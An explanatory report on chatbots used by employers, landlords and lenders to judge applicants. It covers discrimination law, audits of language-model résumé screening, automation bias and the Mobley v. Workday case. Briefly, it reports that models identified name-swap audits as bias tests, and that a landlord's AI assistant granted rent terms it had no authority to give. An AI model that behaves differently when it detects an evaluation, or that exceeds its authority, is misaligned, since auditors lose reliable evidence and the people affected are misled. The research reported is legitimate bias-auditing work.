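# When a general-purpose chatbot makes hiring, tenancy and credit decisions: who owes what to the applicant

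## How a general chatbot comes to judge applicants

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product, such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, that can draft, summarise, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Some employers, landlords and lenders now use these products when handling applications for jobs, homes or loans. A decision that grants or refuses one of these, or sets its terms, is a consequential decision, and both the United States and the European Union regulate how businesses make such decisions. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules with credit scores, tenant-screening reports and résumé filters in mind, which a known supplier sells for a declared use. A business that subscribes to a chatbot buys a general assistant instead, and its staff find uses for it.

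Much of the law depends on who made the software and who used it. A general-purpose AI model is trained software that can do many different tasks. A general-purpose AI system is the product that a company builds on the model and that customers use. ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's language models. The provider is the company that develops or commissions the system and supplies it under its own name, so OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. The deployer is the business or public body that uses the system in its work, in this case the employer, landlord or lender. The applicant usually has no contract with the provider and often does not know that the deployer used a chatbot.

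### The furniture retailer

Take an invented furniture retailer with 60 staff. It hires warehouse workers, offers store credit to customers who want to pay for a sofa in instalments, and lets 12 flats. It pays for one ordinary chatbot subscription, which it bought for writing product descriptions and answering emails, and which its staff now use in all three lines of business. Nobody there has bought a screening tool. If someone asked the owner whether the company used AI to select people, she would probably answer no. (The same retailer is the test case for every rule that follows. For a US rule it trades in the United States, for an EU rule in the EU.)

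Suppose a retailer advertises two warehouse jobs and receives 180 applications. The office manager pastes a long résumé into the chatbot and asks for a summary. That works, so she starts asking for facts, such as whether an applicant has a forklift licence and when he could start. A few days later she asks which of two good applicants is stronger. The following week she uploads the whole folder, asks for a score out of ten for each applicant, and rejects everyone below six without opening their files. Nobody at the retailer decided to adopt a decision tool. Drift is this gradual move from handling information about people to relying on the chatbot to judge them.

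The manager hands the judgement to the model when she asks it which applicant is stronger. When the model only extracts a fact, such as whether an applicant has a forklift licence, she can check the answer against the résumé, and the retailer has already decided that the licence matters. Comparing applicants requires a standard, such as how much weight to give experience relative to reliability, or whether three short jobs are worse than one long one. If the manager hasn't supplied that standard, the model's output still reflects one, and she doesn't know what it is. Scoring applies the unknown standard to 180 people at once and makes the result look like a measurement. Rejecting people without reading their applications removes the last chance for someone to notice a mistake.

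A manager who writes out her criteria and their weights, and asks the chatbot only to apply them, keeps more of the judgement than one who asks for "the best five", even though both get a ranking. Even if the chatbot only summarises the applications, it can tilt the result. If a summary leaves out an applicant's explanation of a two-year gap, the manager may hold the gap against him and believe that she weighed it herself.

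The best evidence on how this works in practice is *Resume-ing Control* (2026), for which Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025. Fourteen discussed using ChatGPT. The recruiters mostly said that they had the final say, and that AI made no decisions or did only low-level tasks. But they also described using generative AI to define the qualifications for a job, write interview rubrics and summarise conversations with candidates. The model can therefore supply the criteria before anyone has applied, so a recruiter who reads every application herself may still be judging it against criteria she did not write.

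Many of those recruiters had not freely chosen to work this way. They cited instructions from senior management, pressure to get through more work, and a flood of applications that candidates had written with AI. They reported marginal gains, and Surati and colleagues worry that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing the skill needed to catch the model's errors. The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers sought out people who already used generative AI in hiring. It also relies on what recruiters remembered rather than on their chat logs.

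A human who signs off at the end may not correct much either. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on the leanings of language models in workplace questions, cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a race-biased AI picked its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without the AI chose across groups at equal rates. At the top of that range, the fact that a person made the final decision is weak evidence that the judgement was their own.

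### How many businesses do this

The most quoted figure comes from *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, a survey of 1,342 US managers that the careers site Resume Builder ran through the online polling platform Pollfish in the summer of 2025. About 65% of the managers used AI at work. Of those, 94% used it for decisions about the people who report to them, or about 61% of the whole sample. The widely repeated percentages for raises and dismissals describe this smaller group, as Gilman (2025) makes clear in *Your manager might be asking AI*. CBS News, in *AI could determine whether you get hired or fired*, mistakenly presented the 94% as a share of all managers. The right-hand column below converts the published figures to the full sample by multiplication.

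| What managers use AI for | Share of managers who use AI to decide about their reports | Rough share of all managers surveyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises | 78% | 48% |
| Promotions | 77% | 47% |
| Layoffs | 66% | 40% |
| Dismissals for other reasons | 64% | 39% |
| Letting AI decide without human input, "often" or "all the time" | 21% | 13% |

Nearly all the managers who used AI named a general chatbot as their main tool: 53% ChatGPT, 29% Copilot and 16% Gemini. Only 32% of those who managed people with AI had received formal training in doing so ethically, and 24% had received none.

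The survey is decent evidence that managers take personnel questions to general chatbots, but weak evidence of how many let the chatbot answer them. The employment lawyers Guy Brenner and Jonathan Slowik began their account on the blog Law and the Workplace with "If a recent survey is to be believed", and that caution seems about right. Resume Builder is a careers site and benefits from alarming headlines about work. The managers reported their own behaviour. "Use" could cover both a manager who had Copilot tidy a table of sales figures before a pay review and one who asked ChatGPT whom to dismiss. Most importantly here, the questions concerned existing employees, not applicants.

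Better data exist on hiring, though they cover AI in general rather than chatbots. SHRM, the main US association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. The most common recruiting uses were writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews.

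Careers sites report much higher figures. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on a Pollfish survey of 1,000 US human-resources staff in March 2026, 73% said their employer used AI in hiring decisions. Some 65% said AI rejected at least some applicants before a person saw them, and 47% thought it might have filtered out people they would have advanced. In Resume Genius' *Hiring Trends Report 2026* (2026), the share of hiring managers whose company screened résumés with AI rose from 35% to 58% in a year.

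The gap between 27% and 73% is too wide to be sampling error. Part of it probably comes from what people count as AI, since some might include an automatic filter in ordinary application software. SHRM's lower figure can also miss informal use, because SHRM asked what organisations had adopted. The furniture retailer has adopted nothing, so its owner would honestly answer "no" even while the office manager was rejecting people by score. None of these three surveys separates general chatbots from purpose-built tools, so nobody can say precisely how many applicants a chatbot has turned down.

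### Homes and credit

The record is thinner still for tenancy, where no court, regulator or news outlet appears to have documented a landlord choosing tenants with a general chatbot. *AI Tenant Screening* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes purpose-built systems that run criminal background checks, assess eviction history and pull credit scores. The Australian software that ranks rental applicants in the University of Sydney's *Algorithms now assess rental applications* (2026) is also purpose-built. An undated article from the Guild of Residential Landlords, *How ChatGPT and AI Can Benefit Landlords and Letting Agents*, lists better tenant screening first among the benefits for landlords, but it is promotional and gives no evidence that anyone followed the advice.

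The closest recent incident involved an existing tenant. Landymore's *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (2026) retells a local television station's report about Laura Mack of North Carolina, who owed $4,000 in rent. She received an email from the leasing office agreeing that she could pay on November 30. Days later she received an eviction notice, and a leasing agent allegedly told her that the office's AI assistant had written the email by mistake. The landlord had introduced the assistant a year earlier to handle questions about rent and maintenance. It ended up granting payment terms, which looks a lot like drift, although nobody was choosing between applicants.

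In March 2026 the mortgage company Better offered lenders an app that puts its underwriting system inside ChatGPT. deBanked's *Fintech Mortgage Lending Platform Integrates With ChatGPT* (2026) quotes the company's sample request, "Can you underwrite this loan?" A purpose-built credit engine does the underwriting, and staff request it through the chatbot. A loan officer might not notice much difference between using the app and asking ChatGPT itself to underwrite the loan.

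Evidence that staff ask the chatbot itself is anecdotal. Lenders Compliance Group's *Shadow AI in Mortgage Banking* (2025) prints a letter from an employee at a mortgage company whose management had told everyone to stop using ChatGPT because some were using it in place of their own knowledge and experience. The letter-writer's circle included underwriters and loan officers. A vendor newsletter, Cobalt Intelligence's *Auto Lenders Hand Underwriting and Collections to AI Agents*, relays that the car-loan company Arivo Acceptance had a team of mostly interns build internal software by describing what they wanted to models such as Claude or Copilot. The newsletter does not establish that the software judged borrowers.

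The EBA (2025), the EU's banking authority, found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) in consumer-facing processes. Common uses included detecting fraud and assisting customers. Its *Special topic* on artificial intelligence also reports growing use of AI to assess creditworthiness, but does not count general-purpose systems separately. A chatbot that decides on store credit, as the furniture retailer's might, is therefore plausible but not yet documented.

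### What a refused applicant can complain of

US discrimination law offers two main theories. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. If the retailer's manager asked the chatbot to leave out anyone over 50, that would be disparate treatment, and using a chatbot wouldn't change that. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group and that the business can't adequately justify, regardless of intent. Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, a law firm's briefing, gives the standard example of an employer that requires a high-school diploma when members of some groups are statistically less likely to have one. EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.

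When a general chatbot drifts into judging applicants, disparate impact becomes the more useful legal theory for most of those refused. A retail manager who asks for "the best five" has expressed no view about race or sex. If the model's answers favour one group, as some tests of language models have found, the retailer may have had no discriminatory intent for anyone to prove.

US credit and consumer-reporting law also requires decision-makers to notify applicants of certain refusals and worse offers, called adverse actions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state its specific, principal reasons even when it used AI, as the National Consumer Law Center (2026) reminded Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The trigger is narrower for housing. Rohit Chopra, then director of the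 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, said landlords must tell tenants when they use a screening report to refuse them or raise the rent. A landlord who used no such report may not owe this notice. The retailer might therefore owe a reason to the customer it refused a sofa on credit but not to the person it refused a flat.

### Executive Order 14281

With Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), President Trump made it federal policy on April 23, 2025 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told all agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes such liability, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. He gave the Attorney General and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission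 (EEOC), which handles job-discrimination complaints, 45 days to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on disparate impact. Agencies responsible for housing and credit got the same deadline, and all agencies had 90 days to review court orders and settlements already in force.

In the order, Trump argues that disparate impact creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. He says employers then protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump's Executive Order*, replies that this misunderstands the law. The two sides disagree about how hard it is for an employer to defend itself. Even when outcomes differ, an employer wins a Title VII case if it shows that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business,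 unless the applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. The order's description omits that defence. But proving the defence costs money, and a cautious employer may prefer to avoid differences in outcomes.

Trump's executive order on disparate-impact liability binds federal agencies, but it can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, twenty years after the Supreme Court first recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. The order also doesn't take away an applicant's own right to sue, and state discrimination laws still stand. Trump asked the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides the state laws that impose disparate-impact liability, but a court would have to agree that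 it does. Federal regulations are easier to change because agencies can rewrite them. In the order, Trump withdrew presidential approval from parts of the rules for federally funded programmes and told agencies to list other regulations for amendment or repeal.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives low scores to warehouse applicants with long gaps in their work history, and most of these applicants are women who left work to raise children. One of these women suspects the pattern. Before the order, she could have hoped that the EEOC would investigate and perhaps sue on her behalf. She must still file a charge with the EEOC before she can bring a Title VII case, but after that she will probably need her own lawyer. The scores that would prove the pattern are in a chat history that only the retailer can open.

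## What tests of language models as résumé screeners have found

Outsiders can't see the retailer's chat history, but they can send the same kind of request to the same models and count the answers. Researchers usually do this with a paired audit, in which they copy a résumé and change only a signal of group membership, most often the applicant's name. If the model advances one version and rejects the other, the name probably made the difference. A single different result could come from a quirk of the two names, so an audit needs hundreds or thousands of pairs.

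Economists first ran these tests on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses two of those experiments as benchmarks. In the 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

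Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on similar pairs. They invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The prompt told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether to give the candidate a phone interview.

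Only pairs in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no help show whether names affected the decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, produced 1,396 of these split pairs. The White-named candidate got the yes in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443. That difference of 510, out of 24,024 pairs in total, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the split pairs should divide about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a division this uneven.

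Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The results for sex, which cover 13 of the models, showed a similar pattern.

| Model | Race gap in yes answers (points) | Gender gap in yes answers (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
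| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suspect that providers first overcorrected in the later rounds of training, which shape how a model behaves, and have since moved closer to neutral. This fits the results for the three OpenAI models among the four audited, which they compare in order of release. But they didn't test the explanation, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about that year's models in general.

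The best-known earlier result points the other way. In a 2024 study, three open models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%, according to a later summary in Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). Black men fared worst, losing out to other candidates nearly 100% of the time, according to GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates*. The models converted each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by how closely the numbers matched. Search software often works that way, whereas a chatbot answers what a manager types. The 85% figure measures how often the models preferred White-associated names, not how much a name changed anyone's chance of an interview.

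Some audits of models that answer questions have also found harm to minority applicants. The literature review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes three audits. In one, hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern shifted with the prompt. In another, Black women got the worst advice across 42 prompt templates. A third used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries and found a preference for White women's names.

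### Adding the employer to the prompt

Real prompts contain more than a job title and a profile; a manager might also paste in the advertisement, a paragraph about the company and a reminder that there are only two vacancies. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested the effect of such details. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, varied the signals of race and sex, and asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open models, whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of fairness principles.

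With a bare prompt, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only candidates in the top 10% brought it back. Every gap that appeared favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and the largest was 12 points.

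Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, and the gap stayed about the same size, so those phrases don't seem to be its main cause. They don't have another explanation, and it seems unlikely that an employer could have predicted any of this from reading the prompt.

The models' stated reasons didn't reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An office manager who asks the chatbot why it gave someone a four would probably get a sensible-looking answer about experience or skills, but that answer could be wrong about what affected the score.

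Karvonen and Marks also found a fix that worked much better than instructions. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers separately for texts that signalled Black people and texts that signalled White people, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its internal numbers to the midpoint along that direction, and they did the same for sex. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, with little loss of general ability. They could do this only on the open models, because the method requires access to a model's internal numbers. OpenAI has that access to the models behind ChatGPT, but a customer with a subscription does not.

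### A null result on newer models

The most recent large audit found almost no difference between demographic groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For hiring, they combined 12 base profiles with 40 names. The models rated each applicant from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no on shortlisting, and ranked applicants in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between groups was 0.2 percentage points, which is effectively zero. Black applicants' hiring ratings were 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, so a slight preference may remain.

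The order of the list mattered at least as much as race or sex. Among four candidates, the one listed first gained about 0.11 of a place, roughly twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference could be chance. This suggests that the order of files in the retailer's folder may matter. If the files are sorted by surname, a preference for early files could benefit ethnic groups whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet.

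A model might also behave better in a test than in actual hiring. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equal every time. Asked later in an open-ended question what the request had been for, they called it a bias or fairness test 89% of the time. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so they may have ranked the four equal simply because the applications were identical. In a disguised version, with candidates of varying quality, the models volunteered that it was a test only 2% of the time, and Vohra and Ravikiran still detected no racial gap, which is fairly reassuring about the models they tested.

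Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal and named no company, so their study doesn't settle whether the gaps found with realistic prompts have gone. Newer training may have fixed the problem, or the right paragraph from a careers page may still bring it back. Running the 2025 prompts on the 2026 models would test this at little cost.

Audits differ in their results partly because they use different formats. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which nine open models had to choose between two résumés. According to the study, the order of the options and the ban on ties were enough to make one group's selection rate 0.39 times the other's, a gap that could be mistaken for severe discrimination. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk found models that favoured minority applicants when rating them one by one but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran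 looked for the same reversal in hiring and didn't find it, though they allowed ties.

### What this means for an employer that never tests

The retailer's office manager therefore can't look up the bias of "ChatGPT" and adjust for it. The published audits used other prompts, often on other models, and none of those described above gave a model 180 applications at once. She doesn't know whether her scores are neutral, favour women or favour men. An instruction at the top of the prompt not to discriminate may help, but in the 2025 tests it failed when the prompts were made more realistic.

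Removing names from résumés is a sensible precaution, but it leaves other clues to an applicant's background. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured applicants whose anonymised résumés mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those whose résumés mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. *Beyond the Name* also found that models could infer ethnic and cultural background from the prose of a résumé without a name.

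She could run her own paired audit by swapping the names on all 180 applications and asking again. This would reveal a gap as large as 12 points, because at least 22 applicants would get different answers under the two sets of names, most of them in the same direction. She would miss a gap as small as GPT-3.5-turbo's, because at that model's rate of split decisions only about ten applicants would get different answers, perhaps seven one way and three the other, which could easily be luck. The result would also apply only to that prompt and that version of the model. Asking the chatbot whether it was suited to the job would give her only weak evidence, because the models in *BiasLab* uniformly leaned towards AI-assisted hiring.

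A name swap also misses anything that isn't tied to the name. A woman with a gap in her work history might get the same score under a man's name, because the model would mark him down for the gap too. Her complaint depends on how many women have such gaps, which can be measured only from the results for real applicants.

Language models can favor résumés they wrote, a preference that no discrimination audit tests for. In simulations reported in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025), applicants whose résumés the screening model had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Writing your own résumé is not a protected trait, so the applicants who lose out have no discrimination claim unless one protected group uses the screening model more than another.

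### Whether people correct the model

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who review a chatbot's suggestions catch a slanted list. The 90% figure that *BiasLab* quotes comes from this experiment, which collected usable data from 528 people recruited online and covered 16 occupations, half well paid and half badly paid. Each person saw five résumés at a time and had four minutes to pick three for interview. Two of the five belonged to White men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who left out the unsuitable candidate therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

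Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set these recommendations. Some favored racial groups equally, some were as biased as real screening models had been in an earlier simulation, and some favored only one racial group.

| What the AI recommended | Chance of a mostly White choice, well-paid jobs | Chance of a mostly White choice, badly paid jobs |
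| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 49% | 41% |
| One White candidate and one other | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three times in four | 75% | 70% |
| Other candidates about three times in four | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| Other candidates only | 9% | 14% |

The middle rows matter most for ordinary use. When the recommendations leaned three to one, people's choices leaned almost exactly as much. People held back a little only when the recommendations were completely one-sided, and even then they mostly followed them. Hiring experience didn't measurably reduce this influence. Even people who called the recommendations poor were swayed by them. For well-paid jobs, advice against White candidates made these people about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates.

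Some features of the experiment make following the AI look worse than it was. The four serious candidates were equally good, so following the recommendation never meant hiring someone worse, and a person short of time had little reason to resist it. Participants had no stake in the outcome. Wilson and colleagues also excluded the roughly 15% of trials in which someone picked the unsuitable candidate, so the figures describe people who were paying some attention. But real shortlists are also full of near-ties, and the office manager has 180 files to get through.

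Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates may have helped. People who did so chose Black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. The individual comparisons were not statistically significant, so the result is worth following up but is not enough to base a safeguard on.

### The four-fifths rule

If the retailer's chatbot favors some groups over others, US regulators can use a rule of thumb to decide whether the difference deserves attention. The rule is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which date from 1978 and appear in the regulations of the EEOC (2024). If one group advances at less than four-fifths of the rate of another, federal agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for the kind of disparity that a disparate-impact case starts from.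 The rule applies to race, sex and ethnic groups, whichever group does worse. The Guidelines don't cover age or disability.

If the retailer's next vacancy attracts 120 men and 80 women, and the chatbot's scores put 36 of the men and 16 of the women through, the selection rates are 30% for men and 20% for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, so the retailer fails the test. If four more women had got through, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the retailer would have passed.

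A result that four people can reverse might be chance. The usual check is a z-score, which divides the difference between the two rates by the variation that chance alone would normally produce. Altogether 52 of 200 applicants advanced, or 26%, so:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/120 + 1/80)) ≈ 1.6

By convention, a difference is statistically significant when z is above 1.96. If the chatbot treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 11% of the time. With ten times as many applicants at the same rates (360 of 1,200 men and 160 of 800 women), the ratio is still 0.67, but z is about 5, and a gap that large would turn up by chance less than once in a million tries.

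Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 can count if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. When the numbers are too small, agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from others who used the same procedure in the same way. If an employer kept no records and a group is under-represented in its workforce, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. They also look first at the whole hiring process, and if the interviews offset a disparity in the chatbot's scores, they usually take no action over the scores.

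An employer whose screening method has an adverse impact has to justify that method, which is hard to do with a chatbot. The EEOC guidelines call for evidence that scores reflect job performance, and for employers to score applicants under standardised conditions. The office manager rewords her request every week, so her conditions are not standardised. She also uses the chatbot to rank applicants, and evidence that supports a pass mark may not be enough to support a ranking.

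These rules may soon be repealed. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring, then removed them from its own rules. The EEOC plans to rescind both the Guidelines and the duty to keep the records, according to *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The existing text still applies until a final rule takes effect. Title VII's disparate-impact liability would survive the repeal, so an applicant could still present the same arithmetic in court, though this would be harder if the retailer no longer had to record who applied.

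### What the provider could see

The invented gap of 10 points is much larger than the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found, which was about 3 points. If the retailer's model advanced 30% of one group and 27% of the other, the ratio would be 0.9, well above the four-fifths threshold. The retailer would need about 3,500 applicants, split evenly between the groups, for a gap of that size to reach statistical significance. At 200 applicants per vacancy, that would take about 17 or 18 rounds of hiring, and the provider would probably have replaced the model long before then.

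The pattern can go unnoticed even if nobody is hiding anything. It is even harder to notice when the manager's requests keep changing, because there may never have been 200 people who went through the same procedure. But ten small retailers that each put 200 applicants through the same chatbot would together match the ten-times-larger example above, and the provider serves all ten.

If one retailer's prompt favours men and another's favours women, their pooled results can look neutral even though both are discriminating. The provider also usually doesn't know the applicants' race or who got the job, and it would have to pick out the screening requests from everything else people type. It might also have promised business customers not to look at their requests.

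A paired audit avoids most of that. The provider could write a few hundred prompts like the ones managers use, including company descriptions and requests for the top 10% of applicants, and swap the names on invented résumés. It could repeat the audit for every new model and, unlike the retailer, change the model if the answers changed with the names. Courts would have to decide, in cases like *Mobley v. Workday*, whether a rejected applicant can ever see such tests.

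## Mobley v. Workday: when the software supplier answers as the employer's agent

Employers use Workday's software to collect job applications and, if they switch on certain features, to score them. The company says it tests its products for bias. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued Workday in February 2023, and his lawyers have tried to obtain those tests. His case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is before a federal trial court in San Francisco. It is about whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in hiring, and employment lawyers are watching it closely for that reason. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. So far, the court has ruled only on which claims may go ahead, who may join them and what evidence each side must hand over.

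Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection in less than an hour. He says another job closely matched the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

Mobley sued only Workday, not the employers. That is unusual, but it suited his evidence, because any one employer might have had a better candidate, and Workday was what the 100 rejections had in common. Workday replied that it only supplied software. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it did not support any theory that would bring Workday under the discrimination statutes, but she let him file a new one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday,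 Inc*. In April the EEOC filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, as the law firm Cooley recounts in *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

### An agent, but not an employment agency

The federal statutes on job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, but not everyone involved in hiring. They define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In his second complaint, Mobley argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent of employers. Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, rejected the first theory and accepted the second.

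These statutes define an employment agency as one that regularly procures workers for employers, and courts have read "procure" to mean "find". Mobley found the advertisements himself and encountered Workday's software only when he clicked through to apply. Screening people who have already applied isn't finding them, so Lin permanently dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

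Under the agent theory, an outside company can be liable in its own right if an employer delegates one of its traditional functions to it. Lin relied on decisions by appeals courts in other parts of the country, one of which had held a benefits administrator liable when its mortality tables led to higher retirement payments for men than for women. Under Workday's argument, she wrote, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes delegating to software from delegating to a person.

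Workday argued at the hearing that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. It relied on a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong anyway. Suing supervisors adds little because they have limited means and their employer controls them closely, but she thought neither was true of Workday.

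Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical supplier that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that without agent liability, nobody would be liable.

The example is good but doesn't quite fit the case, because it concerns disparate treatment. Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional-discrimination claims because he hadn't alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His disparate-impact claims survived, and an employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing about the tool's bias. For those claims, the agent theory fills a practical gap, because the supplier's software has handled far more applicants than any one employer.

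Lin said that many software suppliers are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in determining whom to hire. Nor is the maker of the email program that delivers the rejections. According to Mobley, Workday's tools did more than apply the employer's criteria by rote, because they recommended some candidates and rejected others. A judge considering whether to dismiss a complaint must assume that the facts it alleges are true, so Lin did not decide whether this description was accurate.

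### The age-discrimination collective

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. They have to opt in to join the collective action, and provisional approval only lets the court notify them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) rightly called the standard for this approval a low bar.

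Workday argued that the collective had no members because its software doesn't recommend anyone. But the company had also described a feature, Candidate Skills Match, that rates how well an application matches the job posting as strong, good, fair or low. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin wrote that a person with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if the software can't reject anybody by itself.

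She applied the spreadsheet comparison again. If Workday's software screened out an applicant using only criteria that the employer had chosen, that applicant would fall outside the collective.

Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the relevant period and that hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits in the collective's definition, and that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people uninformed. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants scored by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

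The age claim then nearly failed over whether the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held that only employees can. In January 2026 Workday asked Lin to follow them, pointing out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the Act to cover applicants. It also argued that an earlier decision in the applicants' favour no longer counted after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

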